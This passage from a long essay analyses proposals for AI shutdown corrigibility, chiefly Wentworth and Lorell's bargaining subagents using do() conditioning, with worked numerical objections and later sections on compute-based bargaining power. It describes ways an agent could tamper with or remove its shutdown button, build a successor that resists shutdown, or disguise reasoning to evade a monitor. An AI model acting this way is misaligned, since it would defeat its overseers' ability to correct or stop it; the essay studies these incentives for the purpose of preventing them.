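| Keep it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

With ordinary conditional probabilities, the task subagent counts only the cases where the button is unpressed, and the shutdown subagent counts only those where it is pressed. Keeping the button unpressed after a lottery win moves that case from the shutdown subagent's calculation to the task subagent's. This raises both subagents' expected utilities, so they agree to tamper with the button. Under do(), each subagent counts all three cases whatever the plan, so neither gains from tampering. The critic had assumed ordinary conditioning and accepted this reply.

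The do() operation also prevents a failure known from earlier work on the shutdown problem. An agent that is certain the button will stay unpressed could build a device that presses it if a risky venture fails. The agent would then think the device guarantees success, because a failure would cause the button to be pressed. An agent that uses do() plans as though no device could press the button, so it has no reason to build one.

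The trade Wentworth feared between subagents with opposite wishes about the button does not arise here, because neither subagent thinks a deal would affect when the button is pressed. For the same reason, Thornley's theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, does not apply. Each subagent plans as though preventing a press, causing one and leaving the button alone all had the same result.

### What the subagents agree to

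Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to start by betting all their influence on the button. The task subagent treats a press as impossible, so it gives up all control if the button is pressed in exchange for full control if it isn't. The shutdown subagent is equally willing to make the opposite bet. In Critch's policy, a subagent could lose all its influence by giving zero probability to something that then happened, which looked like a defect. In this design, that loss makes the agent shut down if the button is pressed and pursue its task otherwise.

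The vetoes constrain the first action, which must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. Suppose the agent can build either a factory that makes petrol cars for ever or one that switches to electric cars when someone presses the button. If u₁ rewards petrol cars, the task subagent values the two factories equally because it expects no press, so it would choose the petrol-only factory if that were slightly cheaper. The shutdown subagent expects a press and will veto the petrol-only factory if that factory would leave it worse off than the default.

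The vetoes do not protect the button. Wentworth confirmed to a commenter that the shutdown subagent would not veto removing the button, since it expects a press anyway. The hope is that the task subagent has no reason to remove it. The agent might still destroy the button, or kill the people who could press it, as a side effect of other work. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the design does nothing to prevent this.

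Another commenter thought the agent might lock the button in a vault full of sensors, with no humans nearby. Both subagents have bet everything on the button's state, so they want an accurate reading, and humans might cut the wires or block the camera. Wentworth agreed that both want accuracy and saw this as a reason for them not to tamper with the signal. But the signal is safe only because do() applies to the button. A commenter pointed out that if a designer applied do() to the signal instead, the agent could copy itself without the parts that carry the signal. The agent therefore has a reason to protect the link between the button and its own decisions, but no reason to protect people's access to the button.

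### Bargaining power and vetoes

The subagents still have to bargain over the first action, and Wentworth and Lorell do not specify how. They would give most of the bargaining power to the task subagent, so that designers could see what the system does when it mostly pursues u₁.

A commenter on the proposal asked what unequal bargaining powers could mean when each subagent has a real veto. Any of the n subagents could threaten to veto everything unless it got 1/n of the benefits. Suppose the two subagents can divide 10 units of benefit and get nothing under the default. With bargaining powers of 0.9 and 0.1, Nash's rule gives the task subagent 9 and the shutdown subagent 1. If the shutdown subagent insists on 5, it risks losing only 1, so the threat is worthwhile if it thinks the task subagent has more than a one-in-five chance of giving in. A subagent has more to lose by making threats when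 the designer intends to give it a larger share. With a bargaining power of 0.4, the shutdown subagent would be risking 4, and the chance would have to be above four in five.

If the task subagent has already committed to refusing anything less than 9, both subagents get nothing, as in a commitment race. The commenter suggested three remedies and doubted all of them. One was to base each subagent's bargaining power on how much computation it can use.

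Another was to make some vetoes work only part of the time. If the shutdown subagent's veto works one time in five, the task subagent can expect 8 units by ignoring a threat, so it will concede at most 2. But the veto would then also fail four times in five against a plan to build a successor that nobody can shut down, which is the kind of plan it was meant to block.

The last remedy was to give the subagents beliefs about each other that make threats look unprofitable. A more optimistic subagent would then get more, and the others would use their vetoes only in extreme cases, for example to stop a dangerous successor. But the agent might apply the same fixed beliefs to other systems that resemble its subagents and misjudge how those systems will behave.

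Threats also depend on the default action. The obvious default is to do nothing, but if the shutdown subagent prefers that to working, it will veto all work. One commenter proposed adding a second way to do nothing, which would give the shutdown subagent a reward of 1. This would give it something to bargain for, but if ordinary work is worth −0.5 to it and the default is worth 0, it will accept work only if the agent spends at least a third of its time doing nothing in the rewarded way. Another critic thought that choosing a good default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

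One subagent might also try to destroy the other before the button's state is known, to remove the other's veto. The commenter who raised this noted that Wentworth and Lorell had explicitly assumed it would not happen, and added that the balance might fail if one subagent became much cleverer than the other. Wentworth and Lorell's list of unsolved problems includes subagents breaking out of the negotiation.

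### Multiplying the two utilities

A designer could prevent threats by calculating the bargain from a formula instead of letting the subagents negotiate. A.H. tried this in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem*, using Nash's product with equal bargaining powers but without the do() operations.

The task subagent's utility depends only on the agent's two actions. The shutdown subagent's utility is high if the button is pressed and the agent shuts down, zero if the button is pressed and the agent carries on, and some constant if the button is unpressed. The agent maximises the expected product of the two utilities. If shutting down leaves the task subagent with more than zero utility, the agent always obeys the button, because carrying on after a press makes the product zero.

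The agent may nevertheless interfere with the button. Let p be the probability of a press after the first action, and let v₁ and v₀ be the values of the product with the button pressed and unpressed. The agent maximises

p × v₁ + (1 − p) × v₀.

If v₁ is 0.8, v₀ is 0.5 and p is 0.1, this comes to 0.08 + 0.45 = 0.53. Suppose another first action does the task less well, which lowers both values by 0.02, but raises p to 0.6. The total is then 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.66, so the agent does the task less well to make it more likely that its own button is pressed. By A.H.'s general formula, it would accept this loss for any increase in p of more than about 7 percentage points. If v₁ and v₀ were swapped, it would accept a loss to prevent a press.

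The agent leaves the button alone only if v₁ and v₀ are equal. A designer can adjust the constants to make them equal for one first action, but not for all of them. Suppose the task subagent gets 0.4 if the agent shuts down and 0.8 if it continues, while the shutdown subagent gets 1 if the button is pressed and the agent obeys, and 0.5 if the button is not pressed. The product of the two subagents' utilities is then 0.4 in both cases. If a different first action raises the 0.8 to 0.9, the products are 0.4 with a press and 0.45 without one, so the agent wants to avoid a press.

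A.H. did not intend this to refute Wentworth and Lorell, and noted that they relied on counterfactual expectations, which the formula lacked. In a comment on A.H.'s essay, Wentworth agreed that the do() operations were the main missing piece, because they remove the incentive to manipulate the button. With the numbers used here, an agent that plans as though p will be 0.1 whatever it does has no reason to give up 0.02 in both cases, since doing so only lowers the total from 0.53 to 0.51.

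### Plans based on a false premise

The do() operations remove the incentive by making each subagent plan for a world that does not exist. A commenter called jessicata noted that the agent would therefore bet heavily that the button's state is independent of whether a human presses it, and would lose money to anyone who knew better.

Suppose the operator is equally likely to press the button or leave it alone. An outsider charges 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the button's state does not match what the operator does. The task subagent expects an unpressed button, so it thinks the ticket will pay if the operator tries to press the button, while the shutdown subagent expects a pressed button, so it thinks the ticket will pay if the operator leaves the button alone. Both value the ticket at 50 cents, so the agent buys it and always loses 40 cents.

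Wentworth replied that agents designed to accept shutdown will probably be inefficient in some ways. He would first try adding another subagent that models the button realistically and cares only about making money in the agent's internal betting market. Its bets should correct the agent's probabilities. He did not know whether this subagent would bring back the incentive to interfere with the button. It might, because if it has bet that the button will be pressed, it profits from a press and, unlike the other subagents, knows how to cause one. He and Lorell had also said that bets with outsiders might create such an incentive, and they were less confident that the agent would leave the button alone than they were in their other claims.

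Other readers objected to the false premise itself. One recalled that the 2015 paper had tried to change only the agent's utility function, so that the agent would act as if the button could not be pressed, without believing this. Wentworth answered a similar worry by saying that do() is partly a feature of how the agent plans, as it is for any agent that chooses actions by their causal effects. The agent could therefore estimate the chance of a press correctly and ignore that estimate when planning. It would still buy the ticket, because buying is one of the actions it plans.

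The shutdown subagent's premise might also make it veto investments. Suppose the agent can give up 1 now to gain 10 at every later step. The shutdown subagent expects shutdown before any gains arrive, so it expects to lose 1 by investing and nothing by keeping to the default. Wentworth replied that this assumes both subagents measure losses in the same way. An investment that sets the task subagent back by 1 may be no loss to the shutdown subagent if u₂ rewards only a clean shutdown. The task subagent could also offer something in return, since it expects to gain far more than it gives up. The objection therefore adds a requirement for u₂, which Wentworth and Lorell admit nobody knows how to write.

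### A subagent for every moment

For an agent that runs for a long time, Wentworth and Lorell propose one subagent for each time at which someone might first press the button. The subagent for day 40 maximises u₂ and plans as though someone will first press the button on that day. One more subagent maximises u₁ and plans as though nobody will ever press the button.

The extra subagents are necessary because two alone could agree to bet all future control on what happens on day 1. If nobody pressed the button that day, the task subagent would control the agent permanently, and the button would no longer have any effect. The subagent for day 2 would veto this deal, because it expects no press on day 1 and would therefore expect to lose all control.

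But each new subagent also adds a veto. A commenter on the proposal objected that even if each subagent had only a small chance of vetoing a plan, at least one would almost certainly block it. If 100 subagents each veto 1 per cent of proposals independently, together they block about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The reply was that subagents for neighbouring times want nearly the same thing, so those for day 40 and day 41 will usually object to the same plans. If all 100 always objected together, they would block only 1 per cent.

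The commenter accepted that this might work for a shutdown button. It is harder to extend the design to other instructions, such as baking a cake or building a power plant, with a subagent for every combination of instructions. Ten yes-or-no instructions have 1,024 combinations, so if each subagent independently vetoed 1 per cent of proposals, only about three in 100,000 would pass. Subagents that expect different instructions also have less reason to agree than subagents that expect the same shutdown a day apart from each other.

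### The merged agent's probability of a press

One reader argued that the two subagents together violate the independence axiom, because the combined agent should prefer a lottery over the button's state to either state for certain. Nash's own rule, which multiplies expected utilities, produces this preference if the subagents use ordinary probabilities. With the constants that made A.H.'s two products equal, the Nash product is 0.4 if a press is certain, 0.4 if it is impossible, and 0.45 if it has a probability of one half. The agent would therefore accept some loss to bring the probability of a press closer to one half.

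Wentworth doubted that the whole would violate the axiom. The subagents negotiate over many things at once, so one of them could accept a certain outcome on one issue in exchange for something on another. If the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* extends to this case, they should combine into some kind of expected utility maximiser. He added, however, that the maximiser's probability for the button would mostly reflect the subagents' relative bargaining power rather than what the agent knows about the button.

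To see why, suppose that the subagents agree to maximise a weighted sum of their expected utilities,

w₁ × E[u₁ | do(unpressed)] + w₂ × E[u₂ | do(pressed)],

with weights that add up to 1. As with the imaginary coin in Critch's proof, a single agent would maximise the same sum if it cared about u₁ with the button unpressed and u₂ with it pressed, and gave a press probability w₂ whatever it did. The shutdown subagent's weight has become the single agent's probability of a press.

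Suppose a precaution lowers u₁ by 1 if nobody presses the button and raises u₂ by 5 if somebody does. If w₂ is 0.3, the weighted gain is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and the weighted loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the agent takes the precaution, even if the real chance of a press is one in a hundred. If w₂ is 0.1, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.9, so the agent skips it, even if its operators have announced that they will press the button within the hour. Designers may welcome an agent that prepares for shutdown however unlikely it seems, but they would have to set the right level of preparation in advance.

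They would also have to set it through the weights, which differ from the bargaining powers. When the subagents divided 10 units as 9 and 1, the implied weights were 0.9/9 and 0.1/1, which are equal. The whole therefore acted as though a press had a probability of one half, although the task subagent had nine tenths of the bargaining power. If a new task let the same efforts produce twice as much u₁, the implied probability would rise to two thirds, even with no new information about the button. The whole matches a single maximiser with a fixed false belief only if the subagents bargain once, over everything.

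### Doing without the second subagent

A reader asked why the design needs subagents, when one agent could search for actions that beat the default under both expectations. This would remove the threats and the risk that the subagents attack each other. But many actions may beat the default for both u₁ and u₂, and the agent would still need a rule for choosing among them, which bargaining power was meant to provide.

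A.H. suspected that Nash bargaining fails here because the result is a utility maximiser. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives this some support. It states that no agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 paper's criteria across a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can shut itself off for a reward of zero or tamper with its reward to make it permanently higher than any it could earn otherwise.

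*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) avoids this obstacle with a single agent that maximises only its immediate reward. The agent has a free option to refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown. Its reward for an action is the long-run value it predicts from taking that action and refusing updates, even if it accepts them. It also gets a small bonus for accepting updates.

In Hudson's example, the agent can walk straight to a target and risk a shutdown request on the way, or first detour to a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, and the detour is worth 9. After the change, taking the direct route and accepting requests earns 10 plus the bonus, while the detour earns at most 9 plus the bonus. The agent therefore takes the direct route and shuts down if asked. Hudson reports that the method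 worked in simple grid environments and that, as an instruction in a prompt, it sharply reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

Like Wentworth and Lorell's task subagent, Hudson's agent values its actions as though no shutdown would interrupt them, but it doesn't need a second subagent with a veto. The design therefore involves no bargaining, and any preparation for shutdown has to come from the agent's original goal. Hudson also notes that the agent has no reason to avoid blocking updates if it loses nothing by blocking them, so designers must ensure that it loses at least a little by disrupting the update channel.

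## What happens when computing power sets a subagent's influence

A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* wanted to stop subagents from threatening each other with vetoes, and suggested setting each one's bargaining power by how much computation it can use. The commenter immediately dismissed the idea because it would make everything "more chaotic" and clearly wasn't what Wentworth and Lorell had in mind. Their design assumes that both subagents are already strong, idealised reasoners, so neither should gain much from a faster computer.

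Whether the commenter was right depends on how compute turns into influence. An agent could count compute as votes, so that a subagent with 70 of 100 processors gets a weight of 0.7. Compute could also make a subagent better at bargaining, or be what the subagents bargain over, so that a subagent that wins now has more compute later.

### Compute as a voting weight

Suppose the novelist's writer has 70 processors and her idler has 30, and she weights their utilities by these shares and adds them. The sum is highest when she writes all day. As long as each subagent keeps the same processors, she maximises expected utility with fixed weights and does not behave chaotically.

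The weights are arbitrary, however. A subagent may need many processors because its work is hard to plan, but that doesn't affect how much its goal should count. The rule also penalises efficiency. If the writer finds a better way to outline chapters and gives up half its processors, it has 35 of the remaining 65. Its weight drops to 0.54 and the novelist splits the day, so a writer that foresees this will keep the idle processors.

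One advantage of setting weights in direct proportion to compute is that a subagent can't gain influence by splitting. Suppose a designer tries to protect small subagents by using the square root of compute instead. A subagent with 40 processors then gets a weight of 0.45 against a rival with 60. If it splits into two with 20 processors each, they get a combined weight of 0.54. If the designer instead raises compute to the power of 1.5, the same split cuts the combined weight from 0.35 to 0.28, so small subagents have a reason to merge.

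### Deciding what to compute

Subagents with limited compute may not find the best deal available. Another commenter on the shutdown design pointed out that they might find a bad deal first, such as one that makes the agent resist shutdown, and follow it until they find a better one. The designer could give them a hint, such as the English sentence "have you considered betting everything on the button push?" Wentworth replied that limits on reasoning stop mattering in practice once a mind passes a certain threshold. In his example, an agent that can use the standard statistical description of a gas can predict the gas almost as well as a computer the size of Jupiter could, because chaotic motion destroys all the other information.

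A rival subagent may try to outthink whoever is predicting it. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) analyses bargaining between two parties who must also decide how to use their computing power. In its example, two delivery firms must plan routes, a problem too hard to solve perfectly. Each firm can compute on its own plan, the other firm's plan, or a joint plan that pools their vehicles. At a deadline, one firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for sharing the value of its joint plan. If the other refuses, each firm uses its own plan and receives that plan's value as its disagreement payoff.

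Suppose Alice and Bob run the firms, and Alice will make the offer. With all her computing time, she could produce a plan of her own worth 50 or a joint plan worth 100. Bob's own plan would be worth 40. Larson and Sandholm prove that Bob should spend his computing time only on his own plan whatever Alice does, because its value is the least he will accept. If both know in advance how fast each plan improves, Alice should never divide her time between the two plans. Here she works only on the joint plan, offers Bob 40 and keeps 60, which is more than the 50 she could get alone.

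All of Bob's computing therefore goes into a plan that nobody carries out. Suppose the joint plan would be worth 120 if both computers worked on it. A single agent that owned both would get 120, but Alice and Bob get 100 between them. If Bob then buys a faster computer and his own plan becomes worth 55, Alice would keep only 45 from a joint plan, so she works alone and gets 50. Bob's share has risen from 40 to 55 and Alice's has fallen from 60 to 50, for a total of 105, which is still less than 120.

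Larson and Sandholm also found games in which neither side can settle on a predictable way to use its compute. This can happen when nobody knows in advance who will make the offer. Suppose that each firm has two hours and a coin toss will decide who proposes. After an hour's work, Alice's own plan is worth 10 and Bob's is worth 20, and more time improves neither. A joint plan is worth 30 after one hour and 45 after two. If both firms spend all their time on joint plans, neither has a fallback, so whoever proposes can offer the other nothing and keep 45. Each firm therefore expects 22.5. Bob would do better to spend an hour on his own plan, which raises his expected payoff to 25. But if Alice expects him to do that, she will offer him 20, and he can then expect 32.5 by spending both hours on the joint plan. The only equilibria involve random choices, so "chaotic" is a fair description of this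 case.

More rounds of bargaining do not help. In *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, Larson and Sandholm let the parties take turns making offers while they compute. In equilibrium, both wait until the first deadline, because an early offer reveals too much about what a party has computed. More computing time does not guarantee a stronger position either. In the example where Alice makes the offer, Bob gains 5 if he can keep improving his own plan after her deadline and raise its value from 40 to 45. If he could make the final offer himself, he would give Alice 50 and keep 50, a gain of 10, and the extra time would add nothing.

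The firms have separate computers and hide what they compute, whereas subagents may share a memory. If they do, an early offer reveals nothing new, so the reason to wait disappears. A subagent still has an incentive to neglect the joint plan whenever it can improve what it gets if talks fail. The shutdown design avoids this problem if the default action is fixed in advance, because no amount of computing can then improve either subagent's fallback.

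Larson and Sandholm also assume that the parties can work out how best to use their compute without using any of it. Their general algorithm for this takes time that grows exponentially with the number of computing steps. They suggest doing this work before the bargaining starts, which a designer could do for subagents whose problems are known in advance.

### Does more compute make a better bargainer?

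In the delivery example, compute improves what a party can do alone. Experiments with language models test whether it also improves a party's bargaining. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The models divided items, negotiated treaties or chose which public projects to fund, in groups of up to ten. The researchers measured a model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They separately varied how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model could use to reason before it acted.

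More capable models increased the total value the parties obtained and also took more of it from weaker opponents. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* adds that greater capability did not always bring better results when the parties' interests conflicted strongly.

A larger reasoning budget did not reliably help. This result is more relevant than the findings on capability to subagents that run on the same model, as in Qi and colleagues' market, because they differ in how much compute they can use but not in how capable the model is. The study therefore gives little reason to expect the subagent with more tokens to win. But the findings on capability would apply if one subagent could use its compute to train a better model for itself.

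The thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) shows how one could express skill as bargaining power. In two of its three games, it measures exploitation against the Nash bargain. Suppose two subagents with equal bargaining powers divide 10 units, so that Nash's rule gives each 5. If the more skilful one negotiates 6, the outcome is the same as under Nash's rule with its bargaining power set to 0.6. The powers the designer intended would then describe the result only if the subagents were equally skilled. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords, but the conference version describes treaty bargaining as the game least disturbed by differences in capability. It is therefore still unclear how much skill matters in a particular kind of negotiation.

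Other experiments suggest why extra reasoning may not help. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told language models what their negotiating partners wanted. The models represented these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. Training a model to bargain can improve its results. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way obtained more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including one set to a high level of reasoning. How a model uses its compute may also matter. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* proposes using the extra compute to simulate the opponent during repeated negotiations.

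A difference in skill can also weaken a veto. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied models bargaining over supply contracts when one side had private information. More capable models realised more of the available surplus and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. A subagent with a veto can block such a contract only if it recognises that the contract is worse than no deal. If the task subagent in the shutdown design became much more capable, it could propose a successor that resists shutdown, and the shutdown subagent might not veto it because it failed to notice the resistance.

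These experiments all used separate agents, most of them trained differently. The subagents of one agent may know each other's goals, and a formula may settle their disagreements without persuasion. Skill would then matter less than in these games.

### Compute as the prize

Now suppose that the subagents bargain over compute itself. As with wealth in an internal market, success today can pay for success tomorrow. A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, shows when a lead grows. If one of two subagents has a share s of the compute, its share in the next round is

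s^r / (s^r + (1 − s)^r).

This is the contest function of the economist Gordon Tullock. The exponent r measures how strongly an advantage in compute affects who wins. For a subagent that starts with 60 per cent, the shares develop as follows:

| Round | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
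| 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The ratio of the two shares starts at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each round raises this ratio to the power r, which multiplies its logarithm by r. If r is below 1, the logarithm shrinks towards zero and the shares approach equality. If r is above 1, the logarithm grows without limit and the leader ends up with almost everything.

An even split is therefore stable only if r is less than 1, because each round multiplies a small deviation from one half by r, the slope of the function at that point. When r is exactly 1, every division stays as it is unless disturbed, but none is stable, because nothing corrects accidental changes and a series of them can move the shares anywhere.

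r equals 1 when two subagents search for the best plan by generating ideas at random from the same source. Suppose one has enough compute for 60 ideas and the other for 40. Each of the 100 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the subagent with more compute finds the best one 60 per cent of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which measures how language-model agents improve as they use more tokens, uses independent attempts of this kind as its reference. For these attempts, it puts the gain at exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. In Elo, the chess rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the odds rise in proportion to compute. A gain of 200 points would correspond to an r of 0.5, and 600 points to an r of 1.5.

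Such measurements could therefore show whether a particular agent is at risk, provided they came from contests for compute rather than unrelated tasks. The bargaining experiments suggest that r would be low for subagents that only reason for longer. It could be higher if they invest their winnings in lasting advantages, such as better training.

The share always moves in the same direction or stays put, so the model is not chaotic in the mathematical sense, and anyone who knows r and the starting share can calculate the rest. But when r is above 1 and the shares start almost equal, a tiny chance difference between them can decide the outcome. With r at 1.5, a subagent that starts with a share of 0.51 has about 0.91 after ten rounds, while one that starts with 0.49 has about 0.09.

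The commenter's other complaint, that the result is far from the idealised design, is stronger, because the subagents' influence can change in an orderly way and still move away from the intended weights. If a designer intends the task subagent to have 0.9 of the influence, for example, its share rises to 0.96 and then 0.99 when r is 1.5, and falls to 0.75 and then 0.63 when r is 0.5.

A contest for compute can also use up much of the compute at stake. Suppose that subagents compete for 100 hours of computing and each chooses how many hours to spend on winning them. A subagent that spends x hours against a rival's y wins, on average, 100 × x^r/(x^r + y^r) hours, where a higher r gives the bigger spender a larger advantage. If both spend x, spending one more hour wins about 25r/x more hours, so both stop at x = 25r, where an extra hour spent wins only one hour back. Together they spend 25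 hours if r is 0.5, 50 if it is 1 and 75 if it is 1.5. An even split may thus be stable and still use up a quarter of the agent's compute.

### Weights that drift

Suppose the novelist's weights follow her subagents' shares of compute. The writer starts with a weight of 0.55, and r is 1.5. The writer's weight is 0.57 on the second day and 0.61 on the third. The novelist stops splitting the day when that weight is above 0.6, so she starts writing full time on the third day.

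On the first day, however, she would rather split the third day, because with her present weights a split day scores 6 and a day of writing scores 5.5. So she pays a small fee to book that afternoon off. When the third day comes, a day of writing scores 6.1, so she pays another fee to cancel. She has paid two fees for the working day she would have had anyway, like Ainslie's impatient person who swaps one reward for another and back.

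The weights in Critch's policy also change, but the subagents agree at the start how each observation will change the weights. The novelist could therefore write a complete plan on the first day and have no reason to depart from it later. When the weights depend on computing power, she departs from her plan even if nothing unexpected happens.

Subagents that foresee the drift may prefer to prevent it. Suppose the writer and the idler start with equal shares, r is above 1, and an accident is equally likely to put either one ahead. Each then has an even chance of controlling nearly every later day, and so expects an average of 5 a day. Fixed weights of one half would give each 6 a day, so before they know who will lead, both would sign a contract to keep the weights equal.

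Once the writer has a lead, it will want something in return. Suppose it starts at 0.55 and a friend is visiting on the tenth day, which makes rest that day worth three times as much as usual to the idler. If the drift continues, the novelist splits the first two days and then writes every day, including the tenth. The idler could instead give up its half of the first two days in exchange for half of the tenth. It would lose 12 and gain 18, while the writer would gain 8 and lose 4. With drifting weights, the novelist misses this trade because each day's choice depends on which subagent is stronger at the time.

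But the writer has to keep its promise on the tenth day, when it controls more than 99.9 per cent of the compute and the idler can hardly retaliate. An agreement to stop the drift therefore needs an enforcer that does not depend on either subagent's compute. Without one, the subagents do best to make the agreement early and carry it out at once, for example by fixing the weights in code that neither can change.

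### Budgets and entitlements

The simplest remedy is to give every subagent the same compute in every round. This prevents any lead from growing, but it ignores how much compute each task needs. It also does not make the subagents equally good bargainers, as the example of the small model trained to negotiate shows.

In a milder version, the agent divides a fraction g of the compute equally and lets the subagents compete for the rest. Each round multiplies a small departure from an even split by (1 − g) × r, so the even split is stable if g is greater than 1 − 1/r. When r is 1.5, g must exceed one third. If g is one half, a subagent's share falls from 0.60 to 0.57, 0.55 and 0.54 over the first three rounds. If g is only one fifth, a share that starts at 0.60 rises and levels off at about 0.84, so the subagent gains a large advantage but does not take over completely.

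The designer can also keep each subagent's influence separate from its compute. The weights on the subagents' goals stay fixed, say at 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent sends compute wherever it will improve the overall plan most. A subagent with a difficult task can then use more processors without gaining more influence, provided the subagents can't use the processors to bargain. The designer can prevent that by, for example, having a shared planner search for options and score each one by the fixed weights. This nearly replaces the subagents with a single maximiser, so it doesn't suit a designer who wants a coalition.

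### A coordinator that cannot see what the parts need

Someone still has to decide how much compute each part should get, and a part may be the only one that knows how hard its task is. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014), in *Resource allocation in the brain*, study this problem for brain systems that share a limited supply of resources, such as the glucose and oxygen that neurons need to fire. In their model, a coordinator tries to maximise the total performance of three systems. It knows what one system needs for a basic motor task, but relies on the other two to report what their mental tasks need, and it cannot pay them to report honestly.

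The best rule guarantees each of the two mental systems a minimum. A system can get more only if the other uses less than its minimum. For example, suppose there are 100 units of resources, the motor task could use all of them, and each mental task is equally likely to need any amount from 0 to 100. Suppose also that all three tasks matter equally and that losses grow with the square of the shortfall. Alonso and colleagues' formula then gives each mental system a guaranteed minimum of 20 units.

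| Needs of the two mental tasks | Coordinator that relies on reports | Coordinator that knows the needs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50 | 20 and 20, motor task 60 | 23 and 13, motor task 63 |
| 60 and 5 | 30 and 5, motor task 65 | 30 and 0, motor task 70 |
| 15 and 10 | 15 and 10, motor task 75 | 7 and 2, motor task 92 |

A system cannot gain by exaggerating, because its limit depends only on what the other system requests. But this also means the coordinator cannot adjust for how far a system's need exceeds its limit. Easy tasks get everything they need and difficult ones get far less, whereas a fully informed coordinator would give every task less than it needs. In the case used for the table, Alonso and colleagues put total performance at about 20 per cent below what full information would allow. It would be about 60 per cent below if the coordinator served one system first.

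The coordinator can also work without reports from the systems, by supplying each one at a steady rate and, when one stops consuming, redirecting part of its supply to the other. Alonso and colleagues call this "grab until satiated". A system only has to detect whether it can use another unit, which Minsky's Builder could easily do. Alonso and colleagues present the procedure as biologically plausible, but neuroscientists are still studying whether the brain has a central coordinator and what it does. The model also assumes that coordination itself uses no resources.

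A mild form of feedback returns if the coordinator is unsure how demanding each kind of task tends to be, because it then gives a subagent that needed a lot of compute yesterday a higher limit today. The higher limit responds to evidence about the task, so it need not lead to a takeover. But this assumes that the coordinator learns each day's real needs afterwards, from how well the tasks went. If it saw only how much compute each subagent had used, a subagent that planned ahead could waste compute today to get a higher limit tomorrow.

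The procedure also assumes that every part eventually has enough compute. This is reasonable for a system that only has to recognise a face or follow a conversation, but a subagent whose influence grows with its compute will always take more, however little its task requires. If both mental systems behaved this way, each would take its guaranteed 20 units every time, and the coordinator would learn nothing about what they needed. A designer who wants compute to go where it is useful therefore has to first stop compute from increasing a subagent's influence.

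## Whether a limited agent does better divided or unified

Scarce computing power gives subagents something to compete for, and it may also explain why an agent has subagents. An agent with unlimited computing power could weigh every consideration in one calculation, but a limited agent may do better to give each consideration to a separate part that ignores the rest. These parts will often recommend different actions.

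Wentworth and Lorell argue that conflict between subagents is waste, and that an agent whose subagents can make contracts with each other will remove it. Others have argued that the best design for a limited agent includes some conflict. Both could be right if division helps a weak agent but stops helping as the agent gets stronger, so it matters what division saves the agent.

### Conflict in a design with one purpose

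Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making structures mathematically. They found that under natural physiological limits, the best structure can include "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the whole has a single purpose. Conflict can therefore arise within a collective even when selection acts only on the collective. This is surprising because the parts of a brain share one body and one set of descendants, so natural selection should apparently have removed any conflict between them.

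A small example, which is not theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose the novelist wants only to write as many good pages as she can over her lifetime. Writing today adds pages directly, and resting adds them by making later days more productive. Each day, the values of writing and resting are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The writer can estimate only the value of writing and the idler only the value of resting, and each can send only a yes or a no. The novelist rests if the idler says yes and the writer says no. Otherwise she writes.

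With this rule, she does best if the writer says yes when writing is worth more than about 67, and the idler says yes when rest is worth more than about 33.

| Design | Average value of a day |
|---|---|
| One calculation that uses both values | 66.7 |
| Two parts with the best cut-offs | 64.8 |
| Two parts, with the idler's cut-off raised to 50 | 64.1 |
| One part that sees only the value of writing | 62.5 |

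The idler asks to rest whenever rest is worth at least 40, although a day's writing is worth 50 on average. This low cut-off helps the novelist because the idler's request takes effect only when the writer has said no, and on those days writing is worth just 33 on average. If the idler waited until rest was worth 50, the novelist would do worse, even if the writer moved its own cut-off to 75 to compensate. In the best version of this design, both parts say yes on 22 per cent of days.

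The idler is selfish in the sense that an observer could predict its messages by assuming that it cares only about rest, but it has no payoff of its own and cannot hold out for better terms. The case for division also depends on the limit, because if both parts could send exact numbers, the novelist could compare them and get the full 66.7. Every real agent has some limit of this kind, but the benefit of a particular division can disappear as the agent's capacity grows.

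### Parts that can break

In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, Bisin and Iantchev (2010) argue that division also protects an agent from damage. They compare two ways of connecting three modules. In the unitary design, all three modules connect to one another and produce one decision together. In the modular design, two advisers each recommend an action without consulting each other, and a third module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own.

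Mutations, most of them harmful, strike the modules at random and pass to offspring. In the unitary design, every mutation affects what the agent does. The modular design, with two advisers and a third module, still takes the best action if any two of the three are sound. Suppose that each module has a 10 per cent chance of being damaged. The unitary design then works properly in 73 per cent of agents, those with all three modules sound, and the modular design works in at least 97 per cent. The advisers disagree in at least 18 per cent of the modular agents, usually without affecting behaviour.

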